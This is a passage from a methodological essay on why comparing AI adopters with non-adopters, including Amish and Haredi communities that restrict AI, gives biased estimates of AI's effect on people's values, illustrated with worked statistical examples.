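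People who refuse AI on principle could bias the result in the opposite direction. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) sorted the ethical reasons that scientists who write code gave for not adopting AI. The environment came up 25 times, objections to AI companies and their practices 24 times, and general mistrust 13 times. People who avoid AI to protect the climate probably care more about nature than most adopters do, so comparing the two groups would make AI seem to weaken universalism. People who refuse on religious grounds may instead care more about tradition, so the direction of the bias depends on the principle. Refusal can also be partial. One scientist wrote, "I will only use AI tools if I am desperate", and would count as an adopter in Pew's survey.

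Some communities, such as the Amish and Haredi Jews, restrict their members' use of AI. These members probably value tradition and conformity far more than the average adopter does, so comparing them with adopters would make AI appear to weaken both values greatly. A national survey of 5,000 people will include very few of them, but a study that seeks out people who don't use AI might include many.

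Most studies would pool all four kinds of non-user, so the bias would depend on the mix. Suppose adopters would have averaged 4.5 for universalism without AI, while uninterested people average 4.3 and refusers 5.3. If a fifth of the comparison group are refusers and the rest are uninterested, the group's average is 0.8 × 4.3 + 0.2 × 5.3 = 4.5, and the two biases cancel. If two-fifths are refusers, the average is 4.7, and AI would seem to have lowered universalism by 0.2 points even if it had no effect. Researchers cannot tell these two situations apart if their survey records only whether people use AI.

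### Why older people cannot stand in for younger adopters

Pew's survey included roughly 1,000 non-users aged 65 and over but only about 250 under 30, judging by its percentages. Because older non-adopters are easy to find, a researcher might hope to correct for age and use them to estimate what young adopters' values would have been without AI.

Such a correction would have to deal with differences in both age and birth cohort (people born around the same time). A 70-year-old in 2026 has lived 45 years longer than a 25-year-old, and also grew up in the 1960s rather than the 2000s and 2010s. Since everyone who is 70 in 2026 was born around 1956, a survey from 2026 cannot separate the two differences.

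Suppose 25-year-old adopters average 4.4 for hedonism and 70-year-old non-adopters average 3.4. Perhaps people care less about pleasure as they age, and the older group also scored 4.4 at 25. Or perhaps their generation never cared much for it and scored 3.4 all along. In both cases AI may have had no effect. Or AI may have raised the young people's scores by a full point. All three explanations fit the survey equally well. Even if the older group had filled in the same questionnaire at 25, in 1981, their answers would not show how young people in 2026 would have thought without AI.

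Following both groups over time is of limited help because values change faster in youth. A single correction also would not suit every value. In the earlier Dutch panel, the gap between generations lasted for hedonism, as a cohort difference would, but shrank for stimulation.

It is also unclear whether AI use depends on age or cohort. *Relationship Between Generative AI Use and Life Satisfaction*, a 2024 survey of 1,800 Hong Kong adults, found that more than half of young adults used AI, compared with less than a sixth of older ones. The link with age remained after controlling for education and socioeconomic status, and the researchers suggest that it reflects generational differences. However, retirement could produce a similar pattern, since retired people have no work tasks to give a chatbot. If the cause is generational, most 70-year-olds will use AI in a few decades, and researchers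 will no longer have a large group of older non-users.

Comparing adopters with non-adopters of the same age avoids this problem but creates two others. There may be too few young non-adopters. The Italian survey, for example, had 491 users aged 18 to 34 and only 44 non-users. Young non-adopters may also be unusual for their age. In Gallup's survey, 59% of young people who never use AI said it makes them angry, compared with 18% of daily users. Some of that difference may arise because using AI can make people more favorable to it, but the difference suggests that refusers are more common among young non-adopters than among old ones. Disliking AI doesn't stop most young people from using it. In Pew's survey, adults under 30 were the age group most likely to expect AI to harm society (48%), yet two-thirds of that age group used chatbots.

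### The shrinking remainder

Many people who don't use AI now may start. Pew asked non-users how likely they were to use a chatbot within the next 12 months. 5% said extremely or very likely, 16% said somewhat likely, 12% weren't sure, and 67% thought it unlikely, including 40% who said "not at all likely". If everyone who was at least somewhat likely to start did so, the share of non-users would fall from 51% to about 40%.

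People can be wrong about what they will do, and adoption is sometimes quick. Kanoh (2026), in *What Determines Acceptance of the Generative AI Age?*, cites official Japanese surveys in which the share of people who had used generative AI rose from 9.1% to 26.7% in a year. This implies that roughly one in five people who had never used it tried it that year.

If the people who adopt AI next are those who most resemble existing adopters, the remaining non-adopters become more and more unusual. In an invented population of 100 people, 50 adopt early and have an average tradition score of 3.4, 40 adopt later and average 3.8, and 10 never adopt and average 4.8. Nobody's values ever change, whether or not they use AI.

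| | After 50 people adopt | After 90 people adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters' average | 3.40 | 3.58 |
| Non-adopters' average | 4.00 | 4.80 |
| Gap | −0.60 | −1.22 |

The gap doubles because the 40 late adopters changed groups. They score higher than the early adopters and lower than the people who never adopt, so their move raises both averages. A researcher who ran a new survey at each stage would see tradition rise by 0.18 points among adopters and by 0.80 among non-adopters. The difference of −0.62 would make it look as though AI had held back a general return to tradition.

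The mix of American non-adopters changed between 2024 and 2026. In 2024, 28% of adults had heard nothing about chatbots, and they made up 42% of the people Pew didn't count as users. By 2026, 13% of adults had heard nothing about them, at most about a quarter of non-users. A larger share of non-users now know about chatbots and still don't use them, although the 2026 group also includes people who tried one and quit. Two studies that recruited non-adopters, one in 2024 and one in 2026, would therefore have compared adopters with rather different people, even if both used the same cut-off.

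The group of people who avoid AI may not keep shrinking at every age. Gallup found that weekly AI use among Americans aged 14 to 29 hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, while the share who felt angry about it rose from 22% to 31%.

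## Religious communities that restrict AI

As AI use spreads, researchers may have to look for non-adopters in religious communities that restrict it. Popular writing already points to such communities. The subtitle of *The Amish*, in A Sense of Place Magazine, calls that Christian community a "control group", and an opinion piece in Jewish Journal names Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) Jews as one group that AI will not sweep along.

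A religious community can serve as an unexposed comparison group only if its members don't use AI and their values change as adopters' values would have changed without it. Most Amish seem to meet the first condition, but many Haredim do not. The second condition is doubtful for both groups.

### How an Amish church decides

The roughly 2,600 Amish churches in the United States each make their own rules on technology, according to QOSHE's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), a copy of a New York Magazine article by Erik German. In The Star's *What we can learn from the Amish*, Steve Nolt, a professor of Anabaptist studies, explains that any member of a church district can propose a new technology, the district tries it for a while and then votes, and its bishop can veto the result. Jameson Wetmore, another researcher who has studied the Amish, told Quartz that communities first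 watch how a technology affects outsiders.

One Amish congregation in Holmes County, Ohio, bans smartphones and social media but allows e-bikes, flip phones, solar power and filtered internet access. The rules don't bind teenagers, because the Amish choose baptism as adults. One mother told The Star that after she confiscated her teenagers' phone, they bought another. A baptized 25-year-old with no smartphone may therefore have had one at 18.

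### How Haredi rabbis and filtering companies restrict AI

Haredi Judaism has no central authority either, but a single decision can cover many more people. Many Haredim are Hasidim, who belong to dynasties, each led by a rabbi called a rebbe. In 2023, a 16-member rabbinical court banned AI for the Skver dynasty, as Shtetl's *Skver bans artificial intelligence* (2023) reported. Its members saw AI as a form of unfiltered internet, which leading rabbis had already prohibited, according to Pardes' *Hasidic approaches to AI* (2025).

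By 2026, rabbis were objecting to the act of conversing with AI. In February the Gur dynasty called AI "the evil inclination of our generation", according to Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* (2026). According to a longer report by Israel National News, members may not converse with AI on any device, even for work, and may not use AI-based customer service. Under supervision, they may use some tools that only produce an output, such as an image.

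Other dynasties are more permissive. Israel National News reports that Karlin-Stolin lets adults use AI briefly to find specific, necessary information but bans teenagers from using it themselves, even with a parent present. Members of the Chabad movement went further and asked a professor to build a chatbot that answers questions using rabbinic literature.

Rabbis at a gathering in Lakewood, New Jersey, on January 4, 2026, tried to set a standard on AI across several groups. They had learned that people could reach AI by phone without an internet connection. Keene reports in *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* that the elders of four Hasidic dynasties and more than a dozen yeshivas (religious academies) planned a communal fast against AI. They also resolved to promote phones and phone lines that block it, according to The Yeshiva World's *LAKEWOOD*. Keene considers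 a total ban unlikely, since Haredi leaders wanted one for the internet in 2012 and settled for filters. Byron (2026) points out in *The Jewish Case Against AI* that the decisions did not bind Haredim everywhere and that some other Haredi groups mocked them.

Filtering companies and phone companies do much of the enforcement. In Israel, a rabbinic committee can block phone numbers, but the United States had no equivalent in January 2026, according to Israel National News' *Rabbis in Lakewood warn of AI addiction*. Soon afterwards, a New York committee of rabbis presented an arrangement under which phone companies would block AI numbers on all approved devices, as Kikar HaShabbat's *פסגת ה"ממשיכים" בארה"ב* reports. The arrangement apparently left gaps, since in May the leader of the Satmar dynasty warned that people could still reach AI from a "kosher" phone (one approved for Haredi use),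 according to Israel National News' *Satmar Rebbe warns*.

### How much members use AI

Some Amish use AI. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* retells German's account of Lewis Wengerd, a 21-year-old in Holmes County whose church bans smartphones. Wengerd called ChatGPT from his flip phone when his employer wanted information about an excavating machine. Several of his relatives use it for emails, contracts and other business tasks. According to Futurism's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*, none of the people German interviewed had a smartphone, and they went online through Christian filters, almost entirely at work.

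These are anecdotes, largely from one family of early adopters. Marcus Yoder, a local historian, estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have internet access and that fewer than 10% of those have tried generative AI. In a settlement of about 40,000, that is fewer than 2,000 people, or under 5%. This is one expert's guess and may leave out teenagers with smartphones. But Holmes County is one of the larger and more progressive settlements, so use is probably rarer in most others. Even if Yoder's estimate is several times too low, the Amish use AI much less than Americans over 65, 23% of whom use chatbots, according to Pew's survey.

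The evidence on Haredim is weaker and points the other way. *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) describes an informal 2025 survey by Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University, in which 94% of ultra-Orthodox respondents in the United States used AI at least weekly and two-thirds consulted it about religious law. People who are already online may have been more likely to answer, so 94% is probably too high for Haredim in general. In Israel, only 69% of Haredi adults use the internet regularly, compared with 94% of other Jews (Cahaner and Malach, *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel*, 2025).

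Filters don't reliably keep AI out. *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026), an investigation for the Israeli news site Shomrim, describes a test at a computer center in Bnei Brak, a largely Haredi city. The center's filter had once allowed only email and government websites. Within minutes, Shomrim's reporters got an AI model to discuss sexual orientation, describe theologies that deny God and encourage a supposed yeshiva student to join the army. The test shows what a determined user can get past the filter, but it didn't measure how many residents try. A 32-year-old man from a conservative community told Spiriton that almost everyone there consults ChatGPT, and that several friends had dropped strict filters because they interfered with work.

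Surveys may also miss AI use that people want to hide. The Satmar leader told followers to report anyone with a connection to AI. A Satmar Hasid who uses a chatbot would have good reason to deny it in a survey, and researchers would then count an adopter as a non-adopter.

### Members differ from outsiders in more than AI use

Communities usually restrict a technology to protect something they value. Ems says in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* that Amish leaders worried new technology might weaken people's sense of purpose. The sociologist Donald Kraybill, quoted in Front Porch Republic, describes Amish bargaining over technology as a way of "arresting assimilation into American society". The Lakewood rabbis regard the toil of studying the Torah as holy in itself, and they object that AI spares people that toil. The values that researchers want to measure are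 therefore part of why these people don't use AI.

If churches predict a technology's effect before voting on it, as Wetmore's account suggests, those that accept AI may be the ones it would affect least. Suppose AI would lower concern for tradition by 0.3 points in some churches and not at all in others, and members predict this correctly. The churches it would affect then reject AI, and the others accept it. A study of the accepting churches would find no effect, even though AI would have lowered concern for tradition in the churches that rejected it.

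These communities also restrict much more than AI. The Old Order Amish in German's article don't drive cars, own televisions or connect their homes to the electrical grid, and they speak a German dialect at home. If their values develop differently from those of a neighbor who uses ChatGPT, any of these differences could be the reason. A comparison with Haredim has the same problem, since many of them also avoid television and the open internet.

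Few outsiders resemble members of these communities closely enough for a comparison to separate the effect of AI from the effects of other differences. In Israel, Haredi women have 6.5 children on average, compared with 2.2 for other Jewish women, according to Cahaner and Malach. About 57% of Haredim are under 20, compared with 31% of the whole population. Haredi households earn about 60% as much as other Jewish households, and many married men study religious texts full time. Researchers would find very few Haredi counterparts for secular programmers, or the reverse, so the overlap condition fails almost completely.

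### Thousands of people, a few decisions

A survey of 4,000 people in four communities that ban AI covers only four decisions about AI. Members of a community share leaders, schools and a local economy, so a new rebbe or a quarrel over military service may change many people's values at once. A researcher could mistake that change for an effect of avoiding AI.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the members of a community are. It is the share of the variation in a score that lies between communities rather than among people within them. If researchers survey n people, with m from each community, their average is only as precise as one from this many unrelated people:

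effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose ρ, the share of variation that lies between communities, is 0.05. With 1,000 people from each of four communities, the effective sample size is 4,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.05), or about 79. Surveying more members hardly helps, because each community can add at most 1/ρ = 20 people to the effective sample size. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the average is 0.11 points, not the 0.016 a researcher would get by treating all 4,000 people as independent. A researcher could not reliably detect an effect of 0.1 points, which is smaller than the standard error.

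The Amish are better suited than the Hasidim to a study that needs many independent decisions. Rabbis from ten Israeli cities, London and the United States signed the Gur letter, but it is one decision by one dynasty. Amish churches vote separately, so a study could in principle include hundreds of decisions. Neighboring churches presumably influence one another, so there would be fewer independent cases than votes.

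### People who leave

Spiriton interviewed Malki, a 21-year-old who grew up in an insular Hasidic community and had left about a year earlier. She began to think about leaving when her parents tried to marry her off quickly, and she started using AI around that time. She asked it about the psychological effects of growing up in a large family, about work, and how to tell her parents she was leaving. She says she can't imagine having gone through it without AI.

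One interview isn't enough to tell whether AI changed Malki's values or helped her act on a change that was already under way. In either case, a survey of her former community today would miss her, while a survey of Israeli AI adopters might include her. Surveying only the community's current members would therefore make the values of people who grew up in it look more stable than they are.

Kraybill, Johnson-Weiner and Nolt (2013), in *The Amish*, estimate that about 85% of Amish young people eventually join the church. The other 15% could distort a study of value change. Suppose 1,000 young people start with an average tradition score of 5.0, then 150 of them fall to 3.5 and leave while the other 850 stay at 5.0. A survey of members would show no change, but the average for everyone who started out in the community would have fallen to 0.85 × 5.0 + 0.15 × 3.5 = 4.78, a drop of 0.22 points.

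Sampling only current members of a community can introduce selection bias even if nobody in the community ever uses AI. Researchers can avoid this by sampling people according to where they grew up and continuing to survey those who leave. How researchers define membership can matter a lot. According to Cahaner and Malach, most recruits the Israeli army counts as Haredi no longer identify as Haredi.

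A technology might also affect how many people leave. In an interview reposted by No Tech Magazine (*What's the Amish community's stance on cars?*, 2011), a speaker claims that most young people left the Beachy Amish after the group adopted cars. The speaker gives no figures, and the young people may have had other reasons. If AI had a similar effect, churches that allowed it would lose the members it had changed most, and comparing only those who remained would understate how much AI had changed members' values.

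### Comparing communities that resemble each other

Most of these objections concern comparisons between religious communities and the general public. Such communities are most useful when compared with each other. If two of them share a religion, a way of life and nearly all their rules, but only one allows AI, then users and non-users differ less in beliefs and family size.

Medical researchers have used this approach successfully. In *Innate Immunity and Asthma Risk in Amish and Hutterite Farm Children*, Stein, Hrusch and colleagues (2016) compared the Amish of Indiana with the Hutterites of South Dakota, another Christian farming people. The two groups have similar ancestry and customs, but the Amish keep traditional farms and the Hutterites run large industrial ones. Earlier research had found asthma in 5.2% of Amish schoolchildren and 21.3% of Hutterite schoolchildren, and allergic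 sensitization (an immune reaction to common allergens) in 7.2% and 33.3%, respectively.

The study examined the blood and household dust of 30 children from each group. Dust from Amish homes contained 6.8 times as much endotoxin, a bacterial substance that stimulates the immune system, as dust from Hutterite homes. When the researchers put dust extracts into the noses of mice, only the extracts from Amish homes protected the mice against asthma-like reactions.

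Without the mouse experiment, the study would only have compared two communities, and any other difference between Indiana and South Dakota might have explained the result. The experiment made the proposed cause much more believable. The gap was also large, with asthma four times as common in one group as in the other, whereas AI's effect on values may be small.

For AI, researchers could compare Gur and Karlin-Stolin, two Hasidic dynasties of which only Karlin-Stolin lets adults converse with chatbots. They could also compare members of the same dynasty in Israel and the United States, because phone blocking began at different times in the two countries. However, Israelis have also lived through a war and a bitter dispute over drafting Haredim, and either could have changed their values. Both comparisons would also have only one case on each side.

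Amish churches offer many more potential pairs. Researchers would need churches from the same branch of the Amish, with similar occupations and similar rules on phones and the internet, that reach different decisions about AI. They would have to survey values before the vote, because the churches that later allow AI may already be less traditional. They would also have to follow people who leave and measure actual AI use, as the asthma researchers measured dust, while keeping responses anonymous. Randomized experiments on chatbot conversations could replace the mouse experiments, though so far they cover weeks rather than years.

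The number of churches a study needs depends heavily on how many members use AI. Suppose researchers survey 50 people per church, ρ is again 0.05, and AI shifts each user's score by a tenth of a standard deviation. If everyone in the permitting churches used AI and nobody in the others did, the study would need about 110 churches in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If only half the members of the permitting churches used it, the difference between the group averages would be half as large, and the study would need about 430 churches in each group.

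At the 5% usage implied by Yoder's upper estimates, the difference would be 0.005 standard deviations. Detecting it would take more than two million Amish in each group, several times the Amish population. Surveying values before the vote would reduce the required sample, but not by nearly enough. Researchers could compare only the AI users with members of the stricter churches, but the Amish who use AI now are mostly business owners and their employees, so this would reintroduce self-selection.

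A paired study would also measure the effect of an unusual kind of AI use. John Wengerd, a 19-year-old relative of Lewis, told German that he can't lie in bed asking a chatbot questions, because at home he is riding a horse or feeding chickens. Even a reliable estimate of what AI does to his values might be a poor guide to its effect on someone who talks to a chatbot every night.

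## When the values being measured cause the refusal

Amish churches and Hasidic dynasties restrict AI partly to protect the values that a researcher would want to measure. Individuals can turn AI down for similar reasons without a religious leader telling them to. If many do, part of the gap in values between adopters and non-adopters existed before anyone used AI, and adjusting for age, schooling and income won't remove it. Whether the comparison is still useful depends on how strongly values drive adoption and on what researchers know about people's values beforehand.

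### Moral objections and later AI use

In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, companionship and legal work. Between 6% and 44% opposed AI outright, depending on the use. Most opponents seemed to object on moral rather than practical grounds. They would oppose the use even if it proved beneficial, and they thought that it was wrong everywhere and that a little was as wrong as a lot.

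A single underlying factor best described people's answers, so people who moralized AI art tended to moralize legal AI too. This matters for selection because a general moral stance can keep a person away from chatbots altogether, whereas an objection to AI art might only keep them away from image generators.

The researchers invited participants back 75 and 573 days later for a grading task in which using AI benefited them. Participants used AI 42% less for each standard deviation higher they had scored on moralization. If that drop is proportional, someone one standard deviation above the average used AI about a third as much as someone one standard deviation below it (0.58 × 0.58 = 0.34).

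The researchers measured the attitude before the task, so the task can't have caused it. Earlier experience with AI might have caused it, since half an hour of using ChatGPT made people less worried about AI in the experiment by Haslberger and colleagues. One grading task also covers much less than the decisions people make over years about whether to use AI at work and at home.

Even if a single factor underlies people's judgments of AI, they can find some uses more acceptable than others. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 589 Americans rate items from a list of 100, such as letting AI determine criminal sentences. Average ratings ran from highly unacceptable to fully acceptable, and differences between the items accounted for 36.7% of the variation in judgments. This is compatible with a single factor because one person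 may be more opposed to AI than another across the board, while both find it more acceptable to thank an AI assistant than to let AI sentence people. Even a committed moralizer may therefore accept some uses of AI, and would then count as an adopter in most surveys.

### How closely attitudes to AI follow basic values

An attitude to AI is not a value in Schwartz's sense. One person may reject AI art out of concern for artists' livelihoods, and another because it breaks with the way people have always made art. Their moralization scores could be identical, although the first cares about universalism and the second about tradition. The bias in a study of tradition depends on how much more non-adopters care about tradition than adopters do, and that difference could be much smaller than the difference between the two groups' attitudes to AI.

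Suppose non-adopters score 0.8 standard deviations higher than adopters on moralization, and moralization correlates at 0.2 with tradition. If tradition affects adoption only through moralization, non-adopters will score 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 standard deviations higher on tradition. Even with this weak correlation, the gap is larger than an AI effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

In *AI and values*, Kero, Akyürek and Flaßhoff (2024) measured Schwartz's values directly in a German survey of 1,025 internet users and compared them with respondents' opinions of AI and use of ChatGPT. People who cared more about achievement, stimulation, hedonism, power and self-direction viewed AI more favorably, and people who cared more about tradition viewed it less favorably. Fewer values differed between ChatGPT users and non-users. Users put more weight on stimulation, hedonism and power, and non-users put more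 on conformity. The two groups did not differ much on tradition or self-direction, so the less favorable views of people who valued tradition evidently didn't keep many of them from trying ChatGPT.

The survey took place in March 2023, less than four months after the release of ChatGPT. A chatbot had little time to change anyone's lasting goals, so most of these differences probably came from selection. They may be partly due to age, since younger people care more about pleasure and were quicker to try ChatGPT. The people who try a technology in its first months may also be unusually fond of novelty, and the differences could have shrunk as more people started using it. PsyPost's *Most people rarely use AI* describes research based on browsing records, in which "dark" personality traits such as narcissism predicted heavier use of AI, which fits loosely with the German finding on power.

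Moral objections may also be expressed as practical ones. *An exploratory study of factors influencing the use of Generative AI* (Heavin, Phillips-Wren and Jefferson, 2026) surveyed 215 professionals and students and asked whether using ChatGPT "runs counter to my own values". Those who agreed were less likely to think that using a language model for decisions was a good idea. But trust alone explained 37% of the variation in that opinion, usefulness added 7.5 percentage points, and conflict with personal values added only 1.7.

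The 1.7 points exclude whatever explanatory power values share with trust and usefulness. The three measures overlap a lot, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.71. Somebody who thinks AI is wrong may also call it unreliable and useless, and Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that moralizers typically justified their opposition in practical terms. A survey that asks non-users for their reasons may therefore count some principled refusers as people who distrust chatbots or don't need them.

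### Religious people and AI advice

The evidence suggests that religious people use AI more for moral advice, although the causal diagram of religiosity and tradition assumed that they use AI less. Zheng, Law and colleagues surveyed 695 Americans in two studies in 2025 for *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, asking how often they sought moral advice from an AI chatbot. People who called themselves more religious sought it more often, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.27. For a score based on prayer and attendance at services, the correlations were 0.31 and 0.33, and the association remained after adjusting for age, education, income, social status and politics.

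Religious people in these studies also sought moral advice more often from 13 other sources, none of them religious. On its own, this habit accounted for 81% of the link between religious behavior and AI advice in the first study and 66% in the second. A smaller part of the link came from religious people's greater willingness to see chatbots as moral authorities. Zheng and colleagues conclude that AI supplements older sources of advice rather than replacing them. Some participants may have ticked higher frequencies on every scale, which would produce part of this pattern. The participants came from an online research panel, so people who avoid computers were missing.

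Other evidence on religion is mixed. Duke Fuqua's *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI* reports that religious people prefer AI recommendations more than non-religious people do, but *God or the Machine?* links religiosity to negative attitudes toward AI in a representative sample of 1,021 Chileans and 411 religious Americans. People can also worry about AI and still use it. In a 2026 survey covered by Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God*, around 60% of church leaders used AI for personal purposes at least a few times a month and 24% never used it.

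The direction of the bias may thus depend on what counts as adoption. Religiosity correlated at 0.48 with tradition in Schwartz's Israeli sample. If the correlation were the same among Americans, and religiosity were the only link between tradition and seeking moral advice from AI, those two would correlate at about 0.32 × 0.48 = 0.15. A researcher comparing people who consult chatbots about right and wrong with people who don't might then conclude that AI makes its users more traditional. The same researcher could easily conclude the opposite by comparing people who use AI at work with people who don't.

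### The argument that the comparison cannot work

The case against using non-adopters has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People's earlier values affect whether they adopt AI.
2. People's earlier values affect their later values.
3. Nobody measured the earlier values.
4. Therefore researchers cannot divide the later gap into an effect of AI and a part due to selection.

The evidence for the first premise is good for some values and weak for others. In the German survey, the premise would hold for stimulation but perhaps not for self-direction. There is little doubt about the second premise, because values change slowly in adulthood. The third depends on the particular study, and may not hold if the researcher has access to older surveys.

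A simple model shows why the conclusion follows. Let persistence be the share of a difference in values between two people that remains at a later date if neither uses AI. If AI affects every adopter equally and nothing else separates the groups, then:

later gap = persistence × earlier gap + effect of AI

Suppose adopters score 0.55 points higher than avoiders on self-direction in 2026, and 90% of any earlier gap persists. If the earlier gap was 0.5, the AI effect is 0.55 − (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.10. The effect is 0.01 if the earlier gap was 0.6, and 0.55 if there was no earlier gap. The 2026 survey is equally compatible with all three cases.

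However, the three premises don't determine how large the bias is. If values affected adoption so weakly that the earlier gap was 0.05, all three premises would still be true, but selection would contribute only 0.045 points. An observed gap of 0.55 would then be almost entirely due to AI, and the comparison would give nearly the right answer. A researcher who has only the 2026 survey can't know that the earlier gap was so small. A researcher's options depend on how much they know about people's earlier values and on whether those values were changing.

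### Good measurements from before adoption

If researchers measured everyone's self-direction accurately in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, they can compare adopters with non-adopters who started at the same level. In the model, this means subtracting 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 from the later gap of 0.55, which leaves the true effect of 0.10. Earlier values still drove adoption, but they no longer bias the result because the comparison accounts for them.

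Measuring only the value under study is unlikely to be enough. If conformity keeps people away from AI and also strengthens their concern for tradition over time, researchers studying tradition need to measure conformity too. Measuring all ten values at the start would be safest, and a standard questionnaire already covers them.

Adopters and non-adopters with identical starting values must differ in some other way, or they would have made the same choice. For example, the adopters' employers may have paid for a chatbot. If those employers also sent their staff abroad or promoted them faster, the adopters' values might have changed for reasons unrelated to AI. Comparing people with the same starting values removes the bias that comes from those values but leaves any bias from jobs, health or family life.

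### Noisy measurements

Real questionnaires are less accurate than that. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. The rest comes from mood, misreading and chance. A reliability of 0.7 is realistic for a single value, since students' scores correlated at 0.62 to 0.88 when Schwartz tested them twice.

It might seem that random errors would cancel out in a large sample. They do for the average of each group, so researchers would still correctly find an earlier gap of 0.5. They don't cancel out when researchers match individuals on their scores. Suppose future adopters averaged 4.5 in 2021 and future non-adopters 4.0, and take one person from each group who scored 4.25. The adopter scored below their group's average, partly by bad luck, and the non-adopter scored above theirs, partly by good luck. With a reliability of 0.7, the best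 estimates of their true values are:

adopter: 4.5 − 0.7 × 0.25 = 4.325

non-adopter: 4.0 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 4.175

Two people who look identical on paper actually differ by 0.15 points on average. With a persistence of 0.9, 0.135 of that remains at the later survey. In general:

remaining bias = persistence × earlier gap × (1 − reliability) = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.135

If the true effect is 0.1, the adjusted comparison will give an estimate of 0.235. Selection bias accounts for more than half of that estimate, even though the researchers measured the right value at the right time and adjusted for it. The bias would be 0.171 if the reliability equaled the lowest of the correlations from Schwartz's students, and 0.054 if it equaled the highest.

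Surveying the same people more times before they adopt AI reduces this bias, because the average of several questionnaires is more reliable than one, but surveying more people does not. The table assumes that the errors in different surveys are unrelated and that people's values don't change between surveys.

| Earlier questionnaires averaged | Reliability | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.135 |
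| 2 | 0.82 | 0.079 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.044 |
| 19 | 0.98 | 0.010 |

Surveys can't practically ask people the same questions 19 times before they try a chatbot, but researchers can correct for the measurement error mathematically. The error lowers the measured persistence, the link between earlier and later scores, from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and dividing by the reliability restores it. The correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimate. If researchers believe the reliability is 0.8 when it is 0.7, they will use a persistence of 0.63 / 0.8 = 0.79 and leave a bias of about 0.056, more than half the effect they are looking for.

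### Unmeasured but stable values

Now suppose researchers first surveyed the two groups in 2026, after the adopters had started using AI, and found a gap of 0.55. By 2030 the gap had grown to 0.60. If the gap would have stayed the same without AI, the extra 0.05 is the effect of four more years of use, however large the gap was in 2021.

However, they have measured only part of the effect they wanted to measure, because any effect AI had before 2026 is still mixed with selection in the original 0.55. That earlier effect could be most of the total if values change mainly in the first few months of use. Studying people who first adopt AI between 2026 and 2030 would help, since the first survey recorded their values before they started, but they may react differently from people who rushed to sign up in 2022.

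Stability is a strict requirement, and even a persistence of 0.9 doesn't meet it. At that level, a gap of 0.5 shrinks to 0.45 without AI, because people at both ends drift toward the middle. If researchers have the 2021 scores and subtract the earlier gap from the later one, they get 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05, which is half the true effect. Matching on the noisy scores from the same questionnaire gave 0.235. Two competent teams could therefore analyze the same data and report effects that are both wrong in this example and differ almost fivefold.

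### Values that were already changing

Even accurate measurements from before adoption can mislead researchers if people adopt AI because their values are already changing. Suppose two groups both scored 4.2 for self-direction in 2021, with no measurement error. People in the first group are becoming more independent, by 0.05 points a year, and take up AI as part of that change. People in the second group stay the same and don't adopt it. By 2026 the first group would have risen by 0.25 without AI. If AI adds 0.1, researchers comparing the two groups will estimate its effect at 0.35.

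A change in values can also lead people to refuse AI. Someone who is becoming more religious might give up chatbots and join the comparison group just as their concern for tradition is rising. Comparing adopters with such people would make AI seem to weaken concern for tradition. Temporary changes produce the opposite error. If people try AI during an adventurous phase that would have passed anyway, their appetite for novelty will fall afterwards, and researchers may attribute the decline to AI.

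It can be hard to tell whether a loss of religious belief came before or after exposure to AI. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* combines data on more than three million people and links robots and AI to falling religiosity in countries, metropolitan regions and individuals. In one of its samples, according to Chicago Booth, people whose jobs were one standard deviation above average in exposure to AI were 45% less likely to believe in God than people with average exposure. The study measured that exposure by how important programming was to a person's occupation, not by chatbot use. It explains the link by arguing that automation weakens religion, but people who are losing their faith might also be more likely to become programmers.

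Two or more surveys from before adoption can reveal a steady trend of this sort. They will probably miss a sudden change in values between surveys, such as one that happens a month before someone opens or closes a ChatGPT account.

### When nobody with a conviction adopts

The most difficult case seems to be one in which everyone who holds a particular value refuses to use AI because of it. Suppose 200 people in a population of 1,000 are convinced that using AI is wrong, and none of them use it. Of the other 800, 500 adopt AI and 300 don't. No adopter shares the conviction of the 200, so overlap fails for them, and no amount of data on the 500 adopters can be used to estimate how using AI would affect the values of the 200.

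Researchers may still be able to estimate AI's effect on adopters if they can identify the 200 refusers and leave them out. The estimate requires a comparable non-adopter for every kind of adopter, and the 300 people who simply never took up AI may provide one. Suppose AI has no effect on tradition, the 500 adopters and these 300 people both average 3.8, and the refusers average 5.0. Pooling all non-adopters gives 0.6 × 3.8 + 0.4 × 5.0 = 4.28, so AI appears to have lowered tradition by 0.48 points. Leaving out the refusers removes the whole error in this example. It would therefore help if surveys asked directly about moral objections to AI, though people's objections in 2026 may also reflect what has happened to them since 2022.

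The comparison fails completely if everyone with the conviction refuses and everyone without it adopts. The 800 people without it would all be adopters, and the 200 refusers would be the only non-adopters. A statistical model could still produce an estimate by extrapolating from people with very strong convictions to people with none, but there would be no data to check whether the extrapolation was right.

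Current evidence suggests that, outside a few religious communities, objecting to AI and not using it don't always go together. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) analyzed what students at an elite US college wrote about the influences on their AI use. Of those who wrote about it negatively, between 83% and 92% had used generative AI anyway, compared with nearly all of those who wrote positively. Many people without strong objections also don't use it, since Gottfried and colleagues found that non-users' most common reason was lack of interest or need.

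As AI spreads, though, these uninterested people may start using it, leaving mostly refusers in the comparison group. Within a few years, the comparison could be close to a two-way one between users and refusers, at least among young people in rich countries.

### What survives the argument

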